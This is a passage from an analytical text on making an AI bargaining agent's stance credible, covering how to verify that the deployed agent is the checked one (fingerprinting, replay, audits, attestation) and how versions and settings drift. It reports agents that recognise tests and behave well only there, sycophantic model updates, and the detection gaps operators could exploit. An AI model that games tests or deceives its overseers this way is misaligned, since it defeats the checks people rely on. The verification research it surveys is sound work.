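A bargainer may also want a delegate whose behaviour the other side can't fully predict. In *Equilibrium opacity in ultimatum‐offer bargaining*, Konrad and Thum (2020) study a buyer and a seller who each know exactly what an item is worth to the other. Each can hand the decision to a delegate whose price limit is randomly set either above or below the principal's true limit, by the same amount.

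Suppose an item is worth 10 to the buyer and 4 to the seller. Without delegates, the seller asks for 10 and the buyer gains nothing. If the buyer instead sends a delegate whose maximum price is equally likely to be 8 or 12, the seller gains 4 by asking for 8, which the delegate always accepts, and also averages 4 by asking for 12, which the delegate accepts half the time. With a slightly narrower spread, the seller does strictly better by asking for the lower price. The sale then always goes through and the buyer gains almost 2, even though the delegate's maximum still averages 10.

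The seller can limit this gain with an unpredictable delegate of its own. If that delegate is equally likely to treat the item as worth 1 or 7, the buyer's best spread narrows to 9 and 11, and the price rises to 9. The model has many equilibria of this kind, and in all but two extreme cases both sides choose some opacity. In a large set of these equilibria, a deal is as likely as without delegates, and the buyer is better off.

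The buyer's gain depends on the seller knowing that the randomness is real. A buyer whose delegate would always pay 10 could claim to have sent an unpredictable one and get the same price of about 8. If the seller can't tell the difference, it has reason to suspect the claim is false and ask for 10.

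## Showing that the deployed agent is the one that was checked

Alice's test of the savings agent protected her only because the firm had to use the copy she tested. If the firm can show her programmer an honest agent and then connect a dishonest one to her account, even a perfectly accurate test does not protect her. The copy she tested is the *checked agent*, and the one that handles her money is the *deployed agent*.

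A responder in the 12-euro game has less to gain from a swap, but an unbound agent still does better whenever the proposer offers too little. So the proposer also needs evidence that the responder hasn't switched agents.

An AI agent's behaviour depends on its weights and on its *configuration*, which covers everything else: instructions, tools, memory, sampling settings and any human who can overrule it. The whole stance may be one line of the instructions, such as "refuse any offer below 6". Changing the 6 to a 1 makes the responder unbound without altering the weights. Researchers developed many of the methods below to detect companies that sell access to one model but secretly run a cheaper one. These methods are better at checking weights than instructions.

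### Signed descriptions

The easiest evidence to produce is an agent card, a file in which an operator describes what its agent can do. The operator can sign the card with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. But an operator can also sign a false card. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, found that A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, uses signatures only to protect a message's integrity and leaves decisions about identity to other systems. They describe model cards, the equivalent documents for models, as disclosures that don't prove which model is running.

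An agent with a genuine identity can still make false claims about its abilities. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a security analysis in which a malicious agent used its card to attract tasks that should have gone to others, without faking its identity. Many agents don't have an identity of their own. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% use shared keys for them. A signature made with a shared key doesn't show which agent is bargaining.

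More elaborate credentials tie the signature to particular features of the agent. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a certificate that names the model and contains a hash of the tool list. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. An agent that acquires a new tool therefore no longer matches its certificate. The basic check takes about 97 microseconds. Zhou deliberately leaves out memory and preferences because they change with every conversation. For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only the public description, so the tool's owner could change its code without changing the hash.

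Xu and colleagues address a different weakness, that a credential can be out of date. In their system, the other side sends the agent a challenge before dealing with it, and the agent has to respond with evidence of its current state, such as its context and workload. On a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, the check took seconds and cost less than a dollar in fees. The check doesn't show the agent's minimum acceptable offer.

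A signature makes a false statement hard to disown, but the signed card is still only an announcement unless a court would fine the responder more than it could gain by lying. With such a fine, the card works like the house buyer's bet.

### Comparing the answers of two agents

A sceptical proposer can ask the checked agent and the deployed agent the same questions and compare their answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this comparison as a two-sample test, a statistical method for deciding whether two sets of observations come from the same source.

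Suppose the checked agent refuses an offer of 5 in 80% of runs and the deployed agent refuses it in 50%. Two answers from the checked agent match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and two from the deployed agent match 50% of the time. An answer from one agent matches an answer from the other 50% of the time. The test adds the first two figures and subtracts twice the third, which gives 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. If the agents behaved identically, the result would be zero.

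Even identical agents will rarely show a gap of exactly zero when the number of answers is limited. To account for this, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random many times, and see how often a random split produces a gap as large as the real one. If fewer than 5% of splits do, the tester concludes that the agents differ. For longer texts, Gao and colleagues count the positions where two answers have the same character or token.

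With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of change, such as watermarking the output or storing the weights less precisely (*quantization*). It also detected most cases in which someone had briefly retrained the model. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. The answers from 11 of them didn't match those produced by the weights Meta had released. One service's answers differed from the original model's about as much as an entirely different model's would have.

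A newer method needs only one-word answers. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models in four languages to name a random number, colour or city, among other things. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each favours different answers. Asked 30 times for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median distance was 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between the answers of different models.

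The tester accepts a model as genuine if it falls within a set distance of a trusted reference copy. With all 40 combinations of question and language, the best balanced threshold rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. With eight combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, both error rates were 10.6%. A test with 240 answers costs a few cents at most. If the only question were which model is running, these error rates would be tolerable for a moderate demand.

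The result depends on which copy is used as the reference, though. Bruckner compared two hosts' versions of the same named model in 34 cases, and in ten of them the versions differed more than the closest 5% of pairs of different models did. This doesn't prove fraud, since one host may have had a newer version or openly used quantization. The method also excludes models that must reason before they answer.

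For a bargainer, the bigger problem is that lowering the minimum from 6 to 1 may not change an agent's favourite number. The tester therefore has to ask about low offers, and an operator who recognises such questions can send them to the checked agent while the other agent does the bargaining. Bruckner expects rewording to make the questions harder to recognise, but hasn't yet tested whether the fingerprint still works with reworded questions.

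*AgentProv* (2026) applies a two-sample test to an agent's choice of tools on a fixed set of requests. If a seller's agent had gained a tool for asking a manager to approve a lower price, the test might detect the change, but only if one of the requests led the agent to use the tool.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, hide a signal in the summaries of reasoning that some services show their users. An auditor trains a small add-on for each model so that the model favours a secret set of words, then counts those words in the summaries. This signal is harder to fake than a model's ordinary habits because the service doesn't know the words. But the method needs the service's cooperation, and if different models write the summary and the answer, the signal helps identify only the one that wrote the summary.

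### Why identical weights can give different answers

If a verifier reruns an input on the checked agent and gets a different answer from the deployed agent's, that doesn't prove the agent was changed, because an unchanged agent can give different answers to the same input. Most agents choose their words partly at random, and answers can vary even when the model always picks the word or word fragment (*token*) that it scores highest.

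The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds this to 100, and adding another 0.4 again leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding this to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines, who identify varying server load as the main reason that identical requests get different answers. The type of chip and the software that runs the model can also affect the answer. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) adds that quantization amplifies differences caused by caching, the reuse of earlier calculations.

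These rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which of two tokens scores highest when their scores are almost equal. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may differ too. The Thinking Machines researchers sent one input to a large Qwen model 1,000 times, always taking the top token, and got 80 different outputs. An agent that scores "accept" and "refuse" almost equally could therefore accept an offer in one run and refuse it in the next, even though nobody has changed the agent.

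Zhou found that the reproducibility of outputs varied 5.8-fold across nine models and seven providers. Bruckner found that, with randomness turned off, models gave the same one-word answer every time in 90.4% of cases on a single host and in 84.5% of cases across several hosts.

Special software can remove the variation on fixed hardware, and a verifier can then demand an exact match. For other cases, *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for telling rounding differences from substitution. The operator and the verifier first agree on a seed, a number that determines all the "random" choices. After the agent answers, the verifier runs the whole exchange through a trusted copy of the model and works out which token that copy would have chosen at each point.

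More than 98% of the tokens usually match. Where they don't, the verifier checks how far the agent's token scored below the trusted copy's choice. Suppose the trusted copy gives "refuse" a final score of 7.31 and "accept" a score of 7.30, with the shared randomness included. Rounding could plausibly explain why the agent wrote "accept", but not if "accept" had scored only 4. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs on different chips and software.

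Karvonen and colleagues needed at most 300 tokens to reliably detect weights quantized to 4 bits. Smaller changes, such as a slightly higher *temperature* (the setting that controls how random the model's choices are), usually took a few thousand tokens to detect. With one model, the honest copies varied so much across several kinds of hardware that the standard version of the test missed the temperature change. The method requires nothing extra from the operator, and the verifier can process a finished text several times faster than the model wrote it.

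This kind of replay can reveal more than a change of weights. If the operator secretly told the agent to accept 1 euro, or a manager typed "accept" in its place, the replay would probably show that the declared agent gives "accept" a very low score. But the verifier needs the weights and the complete input, including the instructions and anything the agent retrieved from memory. A firm may be unwilling to show these to the other side, although it might show them to an auditor.

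Replay also comes too late for the proposer, who has to make an offer before seeing the answer. It supports a threat only if the responder expects a penalty for any swap the verifier discovers. As with any cost of backing down, the penalty for a minimum of 6 has to exceed 5 euros if the verifier replays every deal, or 50 euros if it replays one in ten.

### Auditing a sample of requests

Replay is harder when the weights are secret. *Verifiable computation* lets an operator show that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the private data it used. This is far too slow to use on every request, so *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) audits only a sample.

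The operator first publishes a hash of the model it claims to run, which prevents it from naming a different model later. Each time the model answers a request, the operator records the scores behind each token and gives the user a hash of that record. An auditor sends requests that look like any other user's, and reveals itself only after receiving the answer. The operator must then run the same text through the model whose hash it published and prove how far the recorded scores are from the correct ones.

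As in Karvonen and colleagues' method, small differences are normal. With a 70-billion-weight Llama model, 0.017% of the score comparisons in honest runs differed by more than a chosen limit. The share rose to 1.7% when the operator used 8-bit numbers and to 11% when it substituted a smaller model. Guo and colleagues set a threshold for flagging answers that they estimate would wrongly flag fewer than one honest answer in 100,000. At that threshold, they caught 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from 8-bit models and at least 42% of those from substitute models.

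Even a low detection rate is enough to expose an operator that cheats often. Suppose it cheats on 10% of requests and each audit of a dishonest answer has a 1% chance of catching it. Each random audit then has a 0.1% chance of catching the operator, and about 3,000 audits have a 95% chance of doing so at least once. Keeping the records slowed the service by only 0.3 to 1.0%. The audited requests took 400 to 900 times as long as usual, but this hardly matters because there are so few of them.

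Guo and colleagues assume that the operator cheats to save money, which is worthwhile only if it cheats on many requests. A bargainer may want to cheat just once, when a large contract is at stake, and won't mind if doing so takes more computing power. If it cheats on one request in 1,000, the auditor would need about 300,000 audits by the same calculation. If it can recognise the negotiation that matters and cheat only there, audits of other requests will never catch it. The parties would have to agree to let the auditor examine that negotiation.

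The prototype also relied on trusted hardware. Although the system works on ordinary graphics chips, the proof came from a protected area of an Intel processor. An operator could use purely mathematical proofs instead, but they would take much more computation.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) explains how this works for a language model. The operator publishes the model's structure and a cryptographic commitment to its weights, which fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, the operator sends a proof that a model with this structure and these weights produces that output from the given input. The other side can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the operator's hardware.

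Such a proof can cover the one answer that matters, which a sample of audits might miss. It could also cover the instructions if the two sides make them part of the input. An operator who had secretly added "accept anything" to the prompt would then have to prove that the declared prompt led to the same answer, which would usually be false.

The main obstacle is how long proofs take. Karvonen and colleagues report that one system needs about 800 seconds to prove a single step of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token reply would take more than 18 days. Proving a one-word "accept" or "refuse" is more manageable, at least for a small model.

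The proof concerns the weights the operator committed to, and the other side still needs a way to know that these are the weights of the agent it checked. Gong and colleagues also found that an operator can satisfy proofs of inference without showing that the intended model performed the inference.

### Hardware attestation

*Attestation* is signed evidence, usually from hardware, of which software is running. The software runs in an *enclave*, an area of the processor that the computer's operating system cannot read or alter. The processor hashes the software as it loads, then signs a report containing the hash, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The other side checks the signature and compares the hash with the hash of the software it examined.

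*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes enclaves as a computationally efficient alternative to zero-knowledge proofs. Guo and colleagues put the slowdown at about 20% on an NVIDIA H100. However, only some chips support enclaves, and many large operators would have to rebuild their systems to use them. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) applies existing internet standards for attestation to AI agents, so two firms wouldn't have to invent their own format.

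Attestation can cover more than the weights. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), an agent can hold valid credentials while running a compromised model, and hardware can address this by measuring the weights together with the software around them. If the processor also measures the agent's instructions, changing the minimum from 6 to 1 changes the hash.

The hash shows that two pieces of software are the same, but not what either will do, so a proposer who has never examined the agent learns nothing useful from it. The report also depends on the manufacturer, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that the report is only as good as the enclave's design and the list of approved hashes. The report describes the software at launch, so later changes need separate evidence, and it covers only what is inside the enclave. If the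 agent sends its questions to a model on another company's servers, the report identifies the program that sends them but not the model that answers.

For a simple threat, the enclave could hold just the separate acceptance rule described earlier and the only key that can sign a deal. Once the proposer has read the rule and matched its hash to the report, it knows that no deal below 6 can get a signature. It no longer matters which model negotiates or what is in its memory. A manager can't overrule the agent either, as long as the enclave never releases the key and neither side treats an unsigned deal as valid. The responder must also have no second key or agent through which it could make the same deal.

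*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes something similar for agents on shared supercomputers. Its system attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its assigned job, rather than only which software is running. "Accept nothing below 6" could be such a limit, though the system was not designed for bargaining.

### Checking another organisation's agent

Two firms also need a way to exchange this evidence. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) offer a design that covers both the model and its instructions. Each organisation issues identity tokens to its own agents. A token can list the approved model and tools and include a hash of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the agent before any conversation. An agent with such a token must also attach to each request a signed report of what it is currently running. The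 receiving organisation compares the report with the token and refuses the request if they differ.

Nguyen and Husain tested the checks in a simulation with five models. Without any checks, the system never stopped an attacker who replaced the model, because the new model did the job. It stopped 27% of attempts to change the system prompt, and in those cases it was because the model refused to comply. With the checks on, it stopped every attempt of both kinds. All the security checks together added about 174 microseconds per request.

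The design exists as an open-source package, but Nguyen and Husain report no use of it between real organisations. Their simulation ran in a single process on one computer and compared each agent directly with the approved version instead of passing signed reports between separate hosts.

A bargainer should worry more that the reports come from the same computer that runs the agent. Such reports can expose an outsider who has tampered with an honest firm's agent, but not a firm that lies about its own. In the 12-euro game, the responder controls that computer and is the one with a reason to lie. Nguyen and Husain suggest hardware attestation as a remedy but haven't built it.

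The responder also decides which prompt to approve. A hash shows the proposer that the prompt hasn't changed since approval, but doesn't reveal whether it contains "refuse any offer below 6". The proposer needs to read the prompt and compute its hash, or rely on someone it trusts to do both.

### What each kind of evidence covers

In this table, "if disclosed" means that the verifier must receive that part of the agent's input. The last column concerns a person who replaces the agent's answer or makes a deal without the agent.

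| Evidence | Weights | Instructions | Tools | Memory | Sampling | Human override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed description | Claim only | Claim only | Claim only | Claim only | Claim only | Claim only |
| Tests on outputs | Probable match | Only if they affect the tested answers | Only if the test covers tool choices | Only if it affects the tested answers | Larger changes | No |
| Replay with a shared seed | Yes, with a trusted copy | If disclosed | Only their effect on the text | If disclosed | Yes, given enough text | Replaced answers only |
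| Audits of a sample | Frequent cheating only | If disclosed, in audited requests | No | If disclosed, in audited requests | Partly | No, outside audited requests |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Consistent with the committed weights | If part of the proved input | No | If part of the proved input | If the seed is fixed | Replaced answers only |
| Reports from the agent's own host | If the host is honest | If the host is honest | Listed tools, if the host is honest | No | No | No |
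| Hardware attestation | If inside the enclave | If measured | Local code, if measured | Only what the enclave measures | If measured | Only if every deal needs the enclave's key |

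## Version changes and hidden settings

A proposer who has checked the responder's agent knows how it would have answered an offer at the time of the check. But the real offer may come days later, after the provider has updated the model, an employee has edited the agent's instructions, or a manager has decided to answer in person. And if the agent detected that it was being tested, its answers during the check may have been misleading.

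### A new model under the same name

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, with a new version of the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI recognised the problem by 27 April, changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

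OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please) and released the update anyway. The company didn't announce it in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

A model more eager to please might accept offers the earlier version would have refused, though OpenAI did not look at bargaining. A proposer who checked GPT-4o on 23 April and bargained with it on 26 April would have faced a different model without knowing it.

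Some model names are designed to refer to different versions over time. OpenAI lets other firms' software use a recent ChatGPT model under the name "chat-latest". OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new versions under that name on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, and each time OpenAI recommended a different model for production use. Google Cloud offers similar names that switch automatically to the latest stable version of its Gemini models.

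The remedy is to name a fixed version. Under Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to a single version whose weights and configuration never change, and an updated version gets a new ID. The rule doesn't cover the short names of some older models. "claude-sonnet-4-5" was a pointer to the latest dated version of that model, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed version, though it has the same format.

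Even an unchanged model version can behave differently over time, because the provider may change the software around it. Anthropic says that changes to its safety classifiers and the code that samples the output occasionally cause minor differences. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, and advised customers who rely on images to rerun their evaluations. An agent that used either model to read scanned contracts could have bargained differently after the fix.

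A checker can look for such changes by repeating the same offers to the agent at intervals and comparing the answers. Some offers should be close to the minimum, where a small change in the model is most likely to turn a refusal into an acceptance.

Fixed versions are also eventually retired. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice before a public model retires, after which requests to it fail. Claude Opus 4.5 got the minimum, with notice on 23 November 2026 and retirement on 22 January 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. It may also give less notice if safety or compliance requires it. Its schedule gives several versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months, which seems shorter than its rule. A bargainer that wants its stance to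 last a year should therefore expect to have a replacement model checked before the year is out.

### How far the model and its settings move a deal

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, measured how much the choice of model and instructions affects a supply contract. In their game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. The two agents negotiate the quantity and the total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds and get nothing if they fail to agree. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

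| What changes | Buyer's share of the gain |
|---|---|
| Provider, with each model playing a copy of itself | Averages 40% for OpenAI, 50% for Google, 70% for Alibaba |
| Which of two providers' flagship models is the seller | Moves by 7 to 18 percentage points |
| Whether GPT-5.2 or the weaker GPT-5-mini is the seller | Moves by about 17 points |
| Which side the prompts describe as patient | Moves by about 31 to 41 points |

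The patience setting is a number in the prompt. An agent set to 0.9 loses 10% of a deal's value with each further round, while one set to 0.4 loses 60%. The last row compares a patient buyer facing an impatient seller with an impatient buyer facing a patient seller.

Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in how the agents split the gain. The comparison also includes the model's tier, the buyer's demand and who makes the first offer, but not the provider. All four factors together explain only about 15% of the variation between deals, so someone who knows the patience settings can predict which side will tend to do better, but not the outcome of a particular negotiation.

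Both agents also knew both patience settings, so the study doesn't show what happens when one side changes its setting in secret. A principal may want to do this, because with five of the nine models, a buyer whose true patience was 0.9 earned more on average if its prompt gave a lower figure.

The result most relevant to threats involves an instruction, given to every agent, to reject any contract that would lose it money, which is a kind of minimum acceptable offer. When flagship models played copies of themselves, neither side ever broke this rule. When GPT-4o-mini played a copy of itself, one side or the other accepted a losing contract 36% of the time. A firm that switches its agent to a cheaper model may therefore weaken its minimum even if it keeps the same instructions.

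Most of these mistakes came from buyers who overestimated their revenue. A rule like "Refuse anything below 6 euros" requires no revenue forecast and should be easier to follow. Liang and Xu recommend having software check the profit before an agent with a weak model signs anything, and this would also work for a minimum price. They expect the exact shares and error rates to change as providers update their models.

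### Instructions, tools and memory

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the instructions of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok began bringing up South African race relations in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorised, had bypassed its review process, and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub and to prevent employees from changing them without review.

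The published instructions soon proved incomplete. On 7 July, an update elsewhere in the system's code unexpectedly added old instructions to Grok's existing ones, according to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot. Willison found that the published history omitted one of the instructions xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. xAI was publishing its instructions by hand, and Willison suggested publishing them automatically whenever it deployed new ones.

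A proposer that reads a published prompt could make the same mistake. The hash it relies on should cover all the text that reaches the model, including anything other software adds, rather than a file the responder chose to share.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes changes in 2026 that were harder to spot than the obviously odd replies in the Grok cases. Claude Code is a programming tool built on Anthropic's models. On 4 March, the company lowered its default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the tool worse at coding.

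Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April. At first it could not reproduce the problems in its own tests. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a general but inconsistent decline. The memory bug had passed human and automated reviews, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, so the company needed more than a week to find the cause. Customers who used the same models directly, without Claude Code, saw no change, so a checker who tested the models that way would have missed all three problems. A bargaining agent with the memory bug might refuse an offer and, after a long break, no longer have the reasoning behind the refusal.

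An operator can also change an agent during a negotiation. Since 30 October 2026, firms that build agents on one of OpenAI's services have been able to replace an agent's whole list of tools in a running session. For some kinds of tool, the change takes effect the next time the agent calls the model. A seller could show a buyer an agent that has no tool for approving discounts, then add that tool after the first offer.

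Ordinary proof of identity doesn't catch a change in an agent's configuration, because the agent's key and certificate stay the same. Nguyen and Husain's system does check the configuration, but in their simulation it does so only once, when a request first arrives. If that agent passes the request on to other agents, the system doesn't check those agents.

Two firms could instead require a fresh report with every message and treat any unexplained change in the hash as a sign that the earlier check no longer applies. Memory is harder to verify this way because it is supposed to change. A responder can start each negotiation from the memory that the proposer checked, but its agent then loses whatever it has learned since. The responder can avoid this tradeoff by keeping its minimum in a separate acceptance rule, because that rule needs no memory.

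### Agents that recognise a test

Researchers have found that advanced AI models can sometimes tell a test from real use and may behave differently when they do. This shows up as a difference between an agent's test results and its real deals. If an agent refused every low offer in 50 tests but accepts one in its first real deal, the tests probably didn't measure how it bargains in real use. The first proposer has already made its offer by then, but later proposers can learn from the result if they can see it.

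*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses the remedy of keeping the agent unsure whether it is in a test. In the paper's model, a tester decides whether to give a task to an agent that may be aligned or misaligned with the tester. The tester gains G if the agent behaves well in the real task and loses 1 if it behaves badly. A misaligned agent gains R from behaving badly and loses 1 by behaving well. If the tester doesn't use the agent, both get nothing.

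A misaligned agent that can recognise tests behaves well in all of them and badly afterwards, so testing is worthless. Suppose instead that the tester can make the tests look exactly like the real task and erase the agent's memory after each one. The agent then has to choose a single probability of behaving well, g, for both the tests and the real task.

The tester gains from using a misaligned agent if gG is more than 1 − g, so g must be above 1/(G + 1). The agent gains from being used if (1 − g)R is more than g, so g must be below R/(R + 1). If G is 1 and R is 4, for example, both gain when the agent behaves well more than 50% but less than 80% of the time.

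Suppose the tester uses the agent only if it passes all n tests. A misaligned agent does so with probability gⁿ. If it passes, its expected payoff is 4(1 − g) − g = 4 − 5g. Its best choice is therefore g = 0.8 × n/(n + 1).

| Number of tests | Misaligned agent behaves well | Misaligned agent passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% of the time | 40% |
| 4 | 64% of the time | 17% |
| 9 | 72% of the time | 5% |

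More tests catch more misaligned agents and improve the behaviour of those that get through. Chen and colleagues call these the screening effect and the disciplining effect. With four tests, even a misaligned agent is worth using on average. If R is no more than 1/G, no value of g suits both sides, and the tester's best option is to screen out misaligned agents.

Bargaining can be an easier case. In the model, a misaligned agent would rather do nothing than behave well, but Alice's firm earns 25 from honest service and nothing if she walks away. If tests are free and Alice trusts only agents that pass five of them, none distinguishable from the real account, the firm does best with an agent that is always honest. With a single test, its best agent would be honest only 60% of the time.

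In the 12-euro game, a single test is enough to make an agent behave exactly as a bound agent would, provided it can't tell the test from the real offer. Suppose the proposer makes a trial offer of 1 euro, then really offers 6 euros if the agent refused and 1 if it accepted. The agent does best to refuse 1 euro every time.

This relies on the tester sticking to its plan. Once Alice expected honesty, she would be tempted to skip the tests if running them used any resources. Chen and colleagues show that a tester who can't commit can still screen out misaligned agents almost perfectly with enough tests, but can't get the full benefit of disciplining them. If the tester can commit, screening still works when the agent has some imperfect clues about whether a task is real.

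A tester who can't erase the agent's memory could instead randomize the number of tests, so that the agent never knows whether the next task is real. But for this to work, the tester must sometimes use an agent after too few tests, or none. A tester who can't commit to taking that risk gains nothing from the tests.

The hardest assumption to meet in bargaining is that the tester controls what information the agent has. A responder usually runs its own agent and may want it to recognise tests, so the responder could add "this one is real" to the agent's instructions. A neutral host could prevent this by running the agent in both tests and real bargaining and blocking other messages to it. The host would also have to remove small clues, such as the date or the name of the other side. For example, OpenAI offers an experimental setting that regularly gives an agent the current time, which could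 help it work out that a test is over.

### When a person takes over

A manager can override an agent's stance without changing the agent. For example, after the agent refuses an offer of 1 euro, the manager can call the proposer and accept it. Many firms would want someone to have this power. Liang and Xu list human sign-off and escalation procedures among the usual safeguards in automated purchasing, but left them out of their experiment to study the models alone.

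In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a way to send GPT-6 Astra further instructions while it is still producing a response. Users can correct mistakes this way, but a manager could also tell a bargaining agent to give in.

An override weakens a threat to refuse only if it lets a manager approve deals the agent has refused. If the manager can only block deals, low offers still fail. So a firm can keep a human veto to protect against an agent that makes bad deals, and remove only the power to accept less than the minimum. With a veto, though, a proposer who offers 6 might still be refused and so has less reason to concede. The firm should therefore say when it would use the veto.

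Proposers can watch for a sudden request to continue by phone, a long pause after a refusal, or an acceptance that doesn't come from the agent's usual account. These signs come too late to help a proposer who has just conceded, but they are useful to the next one. The stronger remedy, described earlier, is to keep the only key that can sign a deal in an enclave, where no manager can use it.

### Keeping a check up to date

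The older a check is, the more likely it is that something has changed since. Suppose each day brings a 1% chance, independent of earlier days, of a change that would make the responder accept low offers. The chance that no such change has occurred is then 95% after five days, 74% after 30 and 40% after 90.

An expiry date stops the other side from relying on an old check. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, a system that read the dates on certificates stopped every attempt to use an expired one, while a system that ignored them stopped only 54%, and only because the model happened to refuse the request. But an expiry date gives a proposer a reason to wait. If the responder's minimum of 6 expires on Friday and the proposer loses little by waiting, the proposer can come back on Monday and offer 1. The responder should therefore renew the check before it expires.

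A notice period can make a policy binding for offers that expire before the period ends. Suppose the responder must give a week's notice to change its policy, and an offer of 1 euro lapses after two days. The responder can't soften its policy in time to accept. A proposer could try to get around this by keeping the offer open for two weeks, so the policy should also reject each low offer immediately and permanently.

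Checking the configuration again at signing solves most of the remaining problem. A marketplace could refuse to register a deal unless the hash of the agent's configuration matches the one from the original check. A responder that had secretly lowered its minimum would then gain nothing, because its acceptance wouldn't count. This works best if the two sides need the marketplace, for instance to handle payment, since otherwise they could make the same deal elsewhere.

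The responder can also pay a deposit that it loses if it departs from the policy. The deposit must be larger than what the responder could gain by backing down. Alice loses money when her firm cheats, so she has every reason to claim the deposit. The proposer has no such incentive, because when a responder abandons its threat and accepts 1 euro, the proposer keeps 11 euros instead of 2. It won't report the breach, and if the deposit is payable to the proposer, it will gladly promise to give it back. An independent party should therefore hold the deposit, check every deal and have no power to waive the forfeit.

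The simplest rule is that the responder forfeits the deposit after any unannounced change in the configuration, so nobody has to prove why the change happened. An honest responder can accept this rule only if it uses a fixed model version. If it uses a name like "chat-latest", it could lose the deposit because of an update it didn't ask for.

### Putting the probabilities together

We can now estimate q, the probability that the responder will refuse offers below its stated minimum. It will refuse them if the proposer has understood the policy correctly, the deployed agent is the one the proposer checked, nothing relevant has changed since the check, and no person overrides the agent. The probability that all four conditions hold is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones holding.

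The figures in this table are illustrative, not measurements. The largest demand worth conceding is 1 + 9q, rounded down, from the break-even formula.

| | First case | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer understood the policy | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Same agent is deployed | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Nothing has changed | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Nobody overrides it | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| q | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Largest demand the evidence supports | 8 euros | 9 euros |

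Suppose a proposer who hears only an announcement puts q at 0.1. The formula then gives 1.9, so the announcement supports no demand above the 1 euro that an unbound responder gets anyway.

In the first case, raising only the second figure to 0.99 increases q to 0.88, and raising only the third increases it to 0.83, both short of the 0.89 needed for a demand of 9. Perfect understanding of the policy would increase q only to 0.81. A responder in this position should pay for attestation and a fresh check before paying for a clearer explanation of its code.

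The figures have to be conditional because the same firm may be responsible for several of the failures, and multiplying the overall rates would count that firm more than once. Suppose that 5% of firms would override their agents, and that all of them are among the 10% that would deploy a different agent. Once the proposer knows that it faces the right agent, it no longer needs to worry about an override, so the last factor becomes 1 and q rises from 0.80 to 0.84.

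Using the product also assumes that every failure leaves the responder unbound. An updated agent may still refuse low offers, so the true q could be somewhat higher. But an update could also make the agent refuse an offer of 8, which would make conceding less attractive.

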